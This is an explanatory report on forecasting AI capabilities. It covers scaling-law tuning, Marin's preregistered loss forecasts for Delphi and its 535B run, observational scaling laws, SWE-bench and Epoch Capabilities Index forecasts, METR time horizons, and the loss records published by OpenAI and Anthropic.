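Small models need such a long search because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. With four random tries, the chance of finding at least one such setting is therefore about 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger one. A researcher who gives every size the same few tries will tend to underestimate the small models, which distorts the slope of the curve.

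Lourie and colleagues estimate that the remaining gap to the best loss shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of settings tried and γ is the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter. Quadrupling the number of tries halves the gap if γ is 4 and cuts it by a factor of 16 if γ is 1, which is roughly what they found for their larger models. Smaller models need a longer search, but each run takes much less compute. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

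This is good evidence about forecasts of pretraining loss. It doesn't explain the 39%, which concerns the relationship between loss and benchmark scores. Lourie and colleagues argue that models trained on the same data have equal capability at equal loss. If so, a badly tuned model has a higher loss and a correspondingly different score, but it stays on the same curve. Better tuning would move the points along an irregular curve without straightening it. The 2026 paper accepts that these curves are sometimes unpredictable and need not rise steadily.

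Models with the same training loss may not be equally capable. Xu and colleagues found that on a Chinese exam benchmark, small models could outscore larger ones with the same training loss. On GSM8K, models trained at a constant learning rate did better than models with the same loss whose learning rate had gradually decreased. If tuning changes scores in ways that the loss doesn't reflect, it could explain some irregular curves, but nobody has rerun the 46 tasks with thoroughly tuned models to check.

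Even with thorough tuning, long extrapolations were not reliable, because small errors still grew with distance from the tested sizes. Lourie and colleagues compared networks that put normalization layers, which keep internal numbers in a stable range, before each block ("pre-norm") or after it ("post-norm"). When each design had its own estimated loss floor, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at sizes larger than any they had trained, but pre-norm stayed ahead when the two designs shared a floor. They recommended pre-norm because it was easier to tune and had the lower loss at the sizes they had tested.

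## Marin's forecasts published before training

OpenAI published its GPT-4 predictions together with the results, and most of the other forecasts described so far are backtests. Marin, an open project that David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford in 2024, posts a predicted loss before each of its big runs and streams the measurements while the model trains, so anyone can compare the two.

Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalls that the Marin team guessed the settings for an earlier 32-billion-parameter model and simply started training. The loss spiked repeatedly, and the team had to change the model's design partway through. Marin has since released or trained four models with a loss forecast for each.

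| Model | Training compute | Outcome of the loss forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi, 25B parameters | 10^23 FLOP | Within 0.2% |
| Mixture-of-experts, 129B parameters (16B active) | About 10^23 FLOP | Better than predicted, by less than 1% |
| Snowball, 67B parameters (2B active) | About 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Within 1% |
| Mixture-of-experts, 535B parameters (23B active) | About 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Average error of 0.058 early in the run |

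### Delphi

Delphi, released in May 2026, is a suite of models that share one recipe. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) count 88 runs, of which 81 used between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP, three used 10^21, three used 10^22 and one used 10^23. The largest run trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 628 billion tokens. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, a preregistered forecast based on the smaller models came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss.

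The extrapolation factor was about 333. The largest single run in the fit used about 300 times less compute than the target. Marin gives that figure for the forecast as a whole, but all the small runs together used considerably more compute than the largest one.

On the invented loss curve used earlier, an error of 0.2% corresponds to about 8% of the training compute, which is very accurate for an extrapolation this long. Some of that accuracy was probably luck, because the forecasts for the 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP models were apparently worse than the one for the largest model, even though they were much shorter extrapolations. Li and Liu put the Delphi team's average error across the seven larger runs at 0.018, while an error of 0.2% on a loss between 2 and 3 is only 0.004 to 0.006.

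A curve fitted to small runs can only predict a large one if all of them are about equally well tuned. Most of the Delphi recipe exists to ensure this:

- The optimizer, AdamH, holds the overall size of each weight matrix at its starting value. This removes weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training and that developers would otherwise have to tune.
- A rule sets the learning rate for each model, and includes a correction of (T₀/T)^0.3 for the amount of training text. T is the number of tokens, and T₀ is 2.5 billion.
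- The data mixture, the tokenizer and the shape of the learning-rate schedule stay the same at every size.

The correction cuts the learning rate by about three-quarters between a small Delphi model trained on 7 billion tokens and the large one trained on 628 billion. If the rule is right, using the small model's learning rate without this correction would have trained the large model at almost four times the proper rate, and its loss would have been above the curve for reasons unrelated to scale. The Delphi team also ran a search of 3,737 training runs over seven optimizer settings, the kind of thorough tuning that Lourie and colleagues recommend.

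The choice of formula still mattered even with good data. Li and Liu fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' law to the 81 smaller runs, and it missed the seven larger ones by 0.149 on average, eight times the Delphi team's error. One possible reason is that many of the small runs used models that were too large or too small for their compute budget, because the team trained several sizes on each budget to find the best one. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes a model with about one token per parameter, while the 25B model had 25.

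Marin also forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, using the two-step method. The first step predicts the log-probability of the answer options for MMLU, and the loss per byte of text for HumanEval and GSM8K. Delphi models below about 10^21 FLOP score near chance on all three benchmarks, so Marin fitted the second step's S-curve to other developers' models.

Marin's description of Delphi doesn't include predicted or measured scores for these benchmarks, and they can't be inferred from the 0.2% figure because the second step can magnify a small error in the loss.

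Post-training also changes what a model can do. *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* describes a version of the 25B model that was trained further with reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. Its success rate on the training problems rose from about 4% to 29%. Even an accurate forecast of the pretraining loss does not indicate the size of that gain.

### The mixture-of-experts forecast

Marin's next large model was a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for any one token. It used about as much compute as the largest Delphi model. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that the team had preregistered a loss of 2.252 and that the model's final loss was lower. Hall puts the final loss within 1% of the forecast, so it was between about 2.23 and 2.252.

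A lower loss than expected is good for the model, but it is still a small forecasting error. With the floor of 1.5 that Marin assumed for its next model and the exponent from the invented example, an error of 1% here is equivalent to more than a third more compute. A company that had planned its safety tests around the predicted loss would have a somewhat more capable model than it had prepared for, which is more dangerous than having a less capable one.

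Treating a beaten forecast as a success also gives forecasters a reason to be pessimistic. A team that predicts a loss of 2.30 and gets 2.24 looks better than one that predicts 2.23 and gets the same result, although the second team understood its model better. Hall's "within 1%" is a fairer standard because it counts errors in both directions. A range published in advance, which a result could miss at either end, would be better still.

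The forecast also required a new set of small runs. Hall estimates that the mixture-of-experts recipe needs 6.7 times less compute than Delphi's to reach the same loss, although training was only 3.6 times faster on the chips Marin used. On the invented curve, a 6.7-fold gain lowers the loss by about 4%. Applying the Delphi law to this model would therefore have produced an error several times larger than Marin's, even though that law had just proved accurate to 0.2%.

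Snowball, a smaller mixture-of-experts model that Marin trained on 10 trillion tokens, shows how much a better recipe can change benchmark scores. Feuer (2026) reports in *Post-Training in the Open* that the pretrained version of Snowball beats Marin's older 32B model on the tests published with that older model, using a tenth of the training compute.

### The 535-billion-parameter run

In August 2026 Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. This takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. Marin used runs 300 times smaller to forecast the model's loss on Paloma, a benchmark of text from many sources.

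Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, writes that one goal of the run was to show that Marin can train large mixture-of-experts models predictably. The team had trained two such models without loss spikes, and a very different design would have needed a large advantage to justify giving up that evidence. Marin's record therefore comes from designs the team chose partly because it expected them to train predictably.

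Dial led the work on the model's design and spent the month before launch looking for problems that nobody had thought to test for. Several turned up:

- In about one run in ten, roughly one step in 10,000 made the weights of the output layer collapse, because of a numerical error in a calculation split across chips.
- One way of training the token embeddings looked fine at the planned learning rate, where the largest gradient spike was about six times the median. Raising the rate by 20% made the largest spike about 60 times the median, and raising it by 40% made it about 700 times.
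- Without a penalty that keeps the output layer's scores small, the loss blew up in models trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

A scaling law fitted to small runs that trained normally would not have predicted any of these failures. The forecast applies only if the large run also works properly, and much of the effort goes into making sure it does.

#### Two forecasts of the same run

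Marin predicted the run's loss with L = 1.5 + A·C^(−α), fitted to four smaller runs at each stage of training, so the formula gives an expected loss partway through training as well as at the end. Marin assumed the floor of 1.5. In the invented example, raising the floor from 1.3 to 1.7 changes the predicted loss by about 0.06 when extrapolating by a factor of 300.

Li and Liu made a competing forecast with TabPFN, a neural network that fills in missing entries in a table after seeing the completed rows. They gave it 77 measurements from Marin's four smaller runs and the first five from the large run, which was then 3.84% complete. They froze the forecast on 25 August, about five hours before the next measurement.

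Over the next 14 measurements, which ended at 14.6% of the run, TabPFN's frozen forecast had an average error of 0.0216, compared with 0.0576 for Marin's law. But TabPFN had used five early measurements from the large run, while Marin's law had used none. When Li and Liu withheld those measurements, TabPFN's average error rose to 0.0788, worse than the law's. Its advantage came from the early measurements, which a developer could not have had when deciding whether to start the run.

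The law's error was about 2.5% of the loss at that stage. Hall wrote in early September that the run was "lining up with our predictions", which is fair for a run at this scale, but the earlier models' final results matched their forecasts more closely.

Li and Liu gave each measurement a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, and all 14 measurements fell within their ranges. This is weak evidence that the ranges were well judged, because successive measurements of one run are closely related. The range for the final loss was also very wide, from 1.85 to 2.46 around a central forecast of 2.031. The loss had already fallen to 2.25 when scoring stopped with 85% of training left, so the range allowed for the model to finish with a worse loss than it had at that point. Li and Liu preregistered their predictions but settled the scoring rules after the first two measurements had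 arrived.

#### After the crash

The scoring stopped because the public log listed the run as crashed at step 58,020 when Li and Liu checked it on 24 September. But Dial reports that the run finished all 18 trillion tokens on 5 November, almost four weeks ahead of schedule. If it had been only 15% complete in late September, the rest would have had to go about five times as fast. More likely, the log had stopped earlier and training had continued under a new one.

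The finished model differs somewhat from the one Marin had forecast. During the run, the team updated the data mixture, moved to a second planned phase of data, changed how the chips share the work, and lengthened the passages the model trains on from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) had said in advance that the team would keep improving the model, and called the forecast a lower bound on performance.

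That was honest, and it makes sense for a team whose main aim is a good model, but it makes the forecast much harder to judge. A final loss below the prediction could mean that the law predicted too high a loss or that the changes helped. Only a loss above the prediction would clearly count against the forecast. Marin could distinguish these explanations by repeating the changes on its small runs and refitting the law.

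### Language models as forecasters

A developer might also ask a language model how a training run will turn out. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested this on 682 real runs, some of them Marin's. They took 150 runs each from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 232 that individual users had posted online. The model receives the first 20% of a run's curve, its settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicts the curve's value at eight later points.

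The score compares the forecaster's error with that of someone who assumes that the curve will stay at its last observed value:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / error of repeating the last value)

The ratio is a geometric mean over many runs. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a skill of 0.66 means the error was about a third of what repeating the last value would give.

| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
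|---|---|---|
| Loss curves in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.62 |
| Reward curves in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |

On smooth loss curves, a strong language model is barely better than a method that uses only the numbers. A tenth of the run was enough to achieve most of the forecasting skill, because the shape of the curve largely determines the answer. Language models have a real advantage on the noisy rewards of reinforcement learning, and about a third of that advantage comes from reading the description and code. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65 on loss curves but 0.31 on runs posted by individual users, which often have sparse logs.

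None of the methods reliably identified runs that would later fail. Whether a run will fail may be the most valuable thing for a developer to know before spending months on it.

These forecasts all need data from the first fifth of the run, but one smaller experiment is closer to a forecast made before training. Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed by a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of training, so the early curves could not show which model would do better. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ordered all 36 pairs correctly from a description of the change, while picking whichever model was ahead at the time was right 46% of the time. Ranking two small runs is easier than predicting the loss of a large one, but developers make many design decisions using such rankings.

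Adding related past runs to the prompt also helped, cutting the error on loss curves by 39%. TabPFN relies entirely on such records, and Li and Liu found that its predictions tend to be too cautious outside the range of those records. They used it to predict larger models' average score on ten benchmarks from the records of smaller models. For models with a billion parameters, the predictions were 2.4 points too low on average, probably because most of these models scored higher than any model in the records.

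Random variation between seeds limits how accurate any forecast can be, because nobody can tell from the settings or the code which seed will do best. The Delphi team trained three seeds at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, which gives some idea of the spread. The suite Li and Liu used has only one run at 10^23 FLOP, and nobody is likely to train the 535B model twice. A forecast that came within 0.2% of a single result could have missed by more with another seed.

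### What the public record rules out

Marin published its forecasts before training, so its forecasters could not adjust their method after seeing the result, as they could have in a backtest. The project also announces its large runs and trains them in public, so it would struggle to hide a failed forecast. Readers of OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasts cannot check whether OpenAI adjusted its method after seeing the result or left out forecasts that failed.

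A forecaster who preregisters can still choose an easy target. Marin has shown that it can predict the loss to within about 1%, but it has not published a comparable record for benchmark scores or for what its models can do after post-training. Hall writes that because of smooth scaling laws "we know almost exactly what model we'll be getting", but Marin's published record supports this only for loss.

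The models are also well short of the frontier. Feuer places Snowball, after post-training, nine to fifteen months behind the best open models of similar size. Even the 535B run used only about a fifteenth of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3 405B in 2024. Dial adds that a model meant to approach the frontier loses value gradually if it turns out worse than hoped, whereas one meant to be users' first choice is worth little unless it matches the best available. Marin is building the first kind, so it can favor designs it knows will scale predictably. A company building the second kind has more reason to risk a new design, for which its old scaling laws may not hold.

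## Forecasting the next model from the scores of released ones

Marin can forecast its own models because it also trains smaller ones with the same recipe. Outsiders can't do this for the next models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and these companies no longer disclose the training compute of most of their models. But outsiders have the published scores of hundreds of released models, so they look for patterns in those scores and extrapolate from them.

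### Observational scaling laws

Developers use different recipes, so two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got around this by replacing compute with a measure of ability that they extracted from the scores themselves. Their method needs no training runs:

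1. Collect the scores of many public models on ordinary benchmarks. The main analysis uses 77 pretrained models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval.
2. Reduce each model's eight scores to three numbers with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted sums on which the models differ most. One sum gives every benchmark a positive weight and acts as a measure of general ability. It accounts for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and all three together account for about 97%.
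3. Fit an S-curve that relates these numbers to the score on a harder task, using only the weaker models.
4. Put a stronger model's three numbers into the curve to predict its score on the harder task.

The curve is

score = h·σ(β·S + α)

S stands for the model's three ability numbers, β for the weight of each, α for a constant that shifts the curve, and h for the highest reachable score, which was 1 in most of the fits.

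Each ability number rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but only within a family of models, and the line differs from family to family. A tenfold increase in compute raised general ability by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family and by only 0.17 in Pythia, an older open family.

For the main backtest, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. They chose four BIG-Bench tasks that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had listed as emergent. On the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that because too many of the smaller models already had near-perfect scores. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors in points.

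| Task | Error using ability numbers | Error using compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 | 11 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 | 25 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 | 35 |

The comparison puts compute at a disadvantage as a predictor because it fits models from many families to one curve, a problem that outsiders face but a developer with a single training recipe does not. For outsiders, using the ability numbers instead cut the error by roughly half or more.

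Ruan and colleagues also tried to predict how well models work as agents, which use tools and take many steps toward a goal. From the scores of weaker models, they predicted how GPT-4 and Claude 2 would score on AgentBench, a collection of agent tests, with a typical error of 1.5 points. They predicted GPT-4's score on AgentBoard, another collection, with an error of 6 points. These results are encouraging but come from very few models. HumanEval, a short programming test, had the largest weight in both forecasts, so it was the best single guide to agent performance.

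The same approach can forecast how much a prompting technique will help. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores for models that answered directly and another for models that wrote out their reasoning first. For a model as capable as a Llama 2 model trained with 10^23 FLOP, the curves give 7% without reasoning and 19% with it. At 10^24 FLOP, they give 18% and 64%. The predicted gain grows from 12 points to 46, which someone who tested the technique only on the weaker model probably would not have expected.

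In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas, and in September they checked them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the predictions held up. However, they had registered only the formulas in advance, not the predicted scores, because each formula needs a model's results on ordinary benchmarks, which they could get only after the model's release.

The method's main weakness for forecasting before training is that it depends on the model's test results. Once a model is finished, a developer can use its results on cheap tests to predict how it will probably do on an expensive one. For a model that doesn't exist yet, the developer has to guess its ability numbers, either by extending its family's line to more compute or by extending a trend over time.

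### Why averages are easier to forecast

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of the research institute Epoch AI tested the simpler approach of predicting scores directly from compute. When Owen extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute, the forecasts were off by an average of 6 points for the overall BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) score and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

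Averaging scores over many tasks lets the errors offset one another, as in the CORE forecast. It also smooths out jumps. If each of 20 tasks jumps from 0% to 100% at a different scale, the average rises in steps of only five points.

BIG-Bench Hard has 23 tasks. If each task's forecast missed by 18 points, independently of the others, the average would miss by about 4 (18/√23). It actually missed by 6, which suggests that the tasks share some of their error, for example because a new model is better at all of them than expected from its compute. A shared error of roughly 5 points would explain the difference, and averaging over more tasks would not remove that error.

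### A dated forecast for SWE-bench

In February 2025 Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made a forecast with a date on it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each of which people have checked. An agent has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems, and that agents with little tuning would solve 54%. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, 85% and 55%.)

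They first backtested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a measure of general ability, then used it to predict the score. This measure was either the main ability number from observational scaling laws or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The table shows the typical error for models that set a record when they appeared.

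| Starting point | No intermediate measure | Through Elo rating | Through main ability number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 points | 19.7 points | 10.5 points |
| Release date | 12.5 points | 9.5 points | 8.2 points |

Release date gave better forecasts than compute in both two-step versions. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects better methods as well as growing compute. Few record-setting models were available to test on, so small differences in the table mean little.

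The real forecast used release date and Elo because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating. It extended a straight line through the ratings of the record-setting models to 2026, then converted the result into a SWE-bench score with an S-curve.

They made two forecasts because the score depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Their own simple scaffold had a command line, Python and a file editor, and allowed 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with this scaffold. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%.

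The forecast for the best agents was about 5 or 6 points too high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It had earlier reported 82.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a setup that made several attempts at each problem and chose among them. The forecast was good for one made almost a year ahead. Its error was smaller than the method's typical error in the backtests, and a forecast that repeated the 62% would have been about 20 points too low.

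The forecast for simple agents was much too low. On the benchmark's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 74% of the problems with a minimal scaffold that offers only a command line. Pimpale and colleagues used a different scaffold, so the comparison is rough, but the scaffold alone can't explain a gap of 20 points.

Pimpale and colleagues had expected the gap between simple and well-tuned agents to stay at about 33 points, but it shrank to less than ten. The most likely reason is that developers began training models directly to work as agents and to reason at length, so the models could do much of what had previously required a good scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it did not account for the growing use of compute when models answer.

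At the top of the scale, the S-curve probably caused the opposite error, making forecasts too high, because it assumes that agents can eventually reach 100%. They can't if some tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in early 2026 after an audit found faulty tests in many of the problems that models still failed.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was less accurate about this benchmark. It predicted that the best score would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out in August that the best score was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario appeared.

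### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark eventually stops being useful, because the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative test in common, but models released in between have scores on both the older and the newer tests, and those scores link the two sets of tests.

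Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about how weak or strong the model is.

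To fix the units, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The estimates use no information about release dates or compute, so a steady trend over time is a real pattern in the scores.

An ECI forecast can be converted back into a benchmark score. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a steep slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score about 25% on it, a model at 146 about 53%, and a model at 154 about 86%.

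#### The break in the trend

Those two gains match the yearly pace of reasoning models and of earlier models. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the best score among reasoning models has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Reasoning models also started almost 5 points above the trend line for other models.

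The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted for June 2026 by extending two straight lines through Epoch AI's scores. Claude Fable 5 held the record at that point, with a score of 162.5.

| Models used for the line | Growth per year | Forecast for June 2026 | Points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five record-setting models from March 2023 to June 2024 | 2.3 | 133 | 29 |
| Epoch AI's non-reasoning models, up to February 2025 | 6.4 | 144 | 19 |

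The higher line would not have reached 162.5 until spring 2029, nearly three years late. Even that line uses hindsight, since it includes models released after the break. A forecaster in early September 2024 who looked only at this period had five record-setting models, and progress looked slow because almost a year had passed before any model beat GPT-4.

The earlier scores gave no sign of the change. A trend over time assumes that developers will keep finding improvements at about the usual rate, and a new way of training breaks that assumption. Comparing new scores with a forecast range would have revealed the change fairly quickly, though. Epoch AI's 90% range for the non-reasoning line still included o1-mini in September 2024, but o1 scored 142.7 in December, above the upper limit of 139.2.

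Researchers can't date the break precisely. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put it in April 2024, before any reasoning model was public, and found that growth had sped up by 90%. For METR's time horizon, a separate measure, Epoch AI found a 40% speedup in October 2024. Judging by the developers' loss records, better pretraining may also have contributed to the speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* adds that the speedup may be smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to check, because reasoning models learn mainly from tasks that a computer can grade.

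*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the index, proposes using it to make forecasts and detect sudden accelerations. Epoch AI's current trend line predicts a record score of 169.9 at the end of 2026, with a 90% range of 166.2 to 176.3.

A second break may already have happened. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

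Epoch AI's public scores fit it only partly. Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5. But the highest score from any company stayed close to its straight-line trend over the same period. Some of Anthropic's faster progress was therefore catching up with OpenAI and Google, at least among released models.

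### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures ability in units that are easier to picture. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR works it out in three steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the average of their successful times, or an estimate where it has no reliable times.
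2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

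*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper from March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. After t months, a horizon that doubles every d months has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). Starting from one hour, which is about where the best model stood in March 2025, the two rates give:

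| Months later | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 12 | 3.3 hours | 10 hours |
| 18 | 5.9 hours | 32 hours |
| 24 | 11 hours | 102 hours |

After 18 months, the faster trend is more than five times as high as the slower one. It predicts a model that can do most of a week's work, rather than most of a day's.

The seven-month doubling trend predicted a horizon of about 7 hours for November 2026, 20 months after the first paper. Kinniment and colleagues report up to 27 hours for public models, almost four times the forecast. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024, a rate that would have predicted 32 hours. METR's 2025 paper estimated that models would complete month-long tasks (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2030, or as early as the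 start of 2027 if the recent pace continued.

In early 2025, a forecaster had reason to prefer the slower trend, which was based on six years of data. The faster one was based on only six data points, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. That post predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' compute. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is equivalent to the tenfold annual growth the post described, so it shows no slowdown yet.

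#### How well the horizon can be measured

Estimates of the recent rate have varied a lot. ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time for that year at about 135 days. METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave 89 days for the period since 2024. The November figure is about 110 days. These estimates cover different periods and tasks, but extending the 89-day rate for 18 months would predict about twice as much growth as extending the 110-day rate.

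The choice of tasks accounts for some of this. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the others. In May 2026 it warned that measurements from that set were unreliable above 16 hours. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks, so comparing it with the one-hour starting point gives only a rough score for the 2025 forecasts.

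When the tasks stay the same, the growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. No variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short.

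The difficulty added by a tenfold increase in task length also depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could explain part of the fast growth from GPT-4's horizon of under 4 minutes to the one-hour horizons of early 2025, but not the growth since then, because difficulty rises steadily with task length above 30 minutes.

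Forecasters who know all this still struggle. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a middle 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours), more than double the previous record. Cotra then called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The original forecast looks good again after a horizon of 27 hours was reported in November, as far as the old and new tasks can be compared.

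Even an accurate horizon forecast may be a poor guide to how a model handles ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from ECI scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some difference is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. But a company that planned its staffing or safety tests around the extrapolated horizon would expect a model to handle a week of real work when it could reliably handle about an hour.

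## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss records say about capabilities

Outsiders have forecast capabilities from released models' scores, partly because developers used to keep their pretraining losses secret. OpenAI published its loss history on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic published its own on 4 December. Readers can now compare loss, which developers predict fairly well, with what the finished models could do.

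### The two records

OpenAI measured all its models on the same code from its own codebase. Pachocki treats pretraining as training a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can store it in less space. A model with a loss of 0.91 could store the test code in about 1.31 bits per token, and one with a loss of 0.76 would need about 1.10.

The table lists the losses and milestones from KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model with each loss gives to the correct token.

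| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | over 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

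The loss fell unevenly. Mowshowitz points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than a lower loss.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, presented the company's loss record. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan writes that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the later reinforcement learning. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher ability score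 than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

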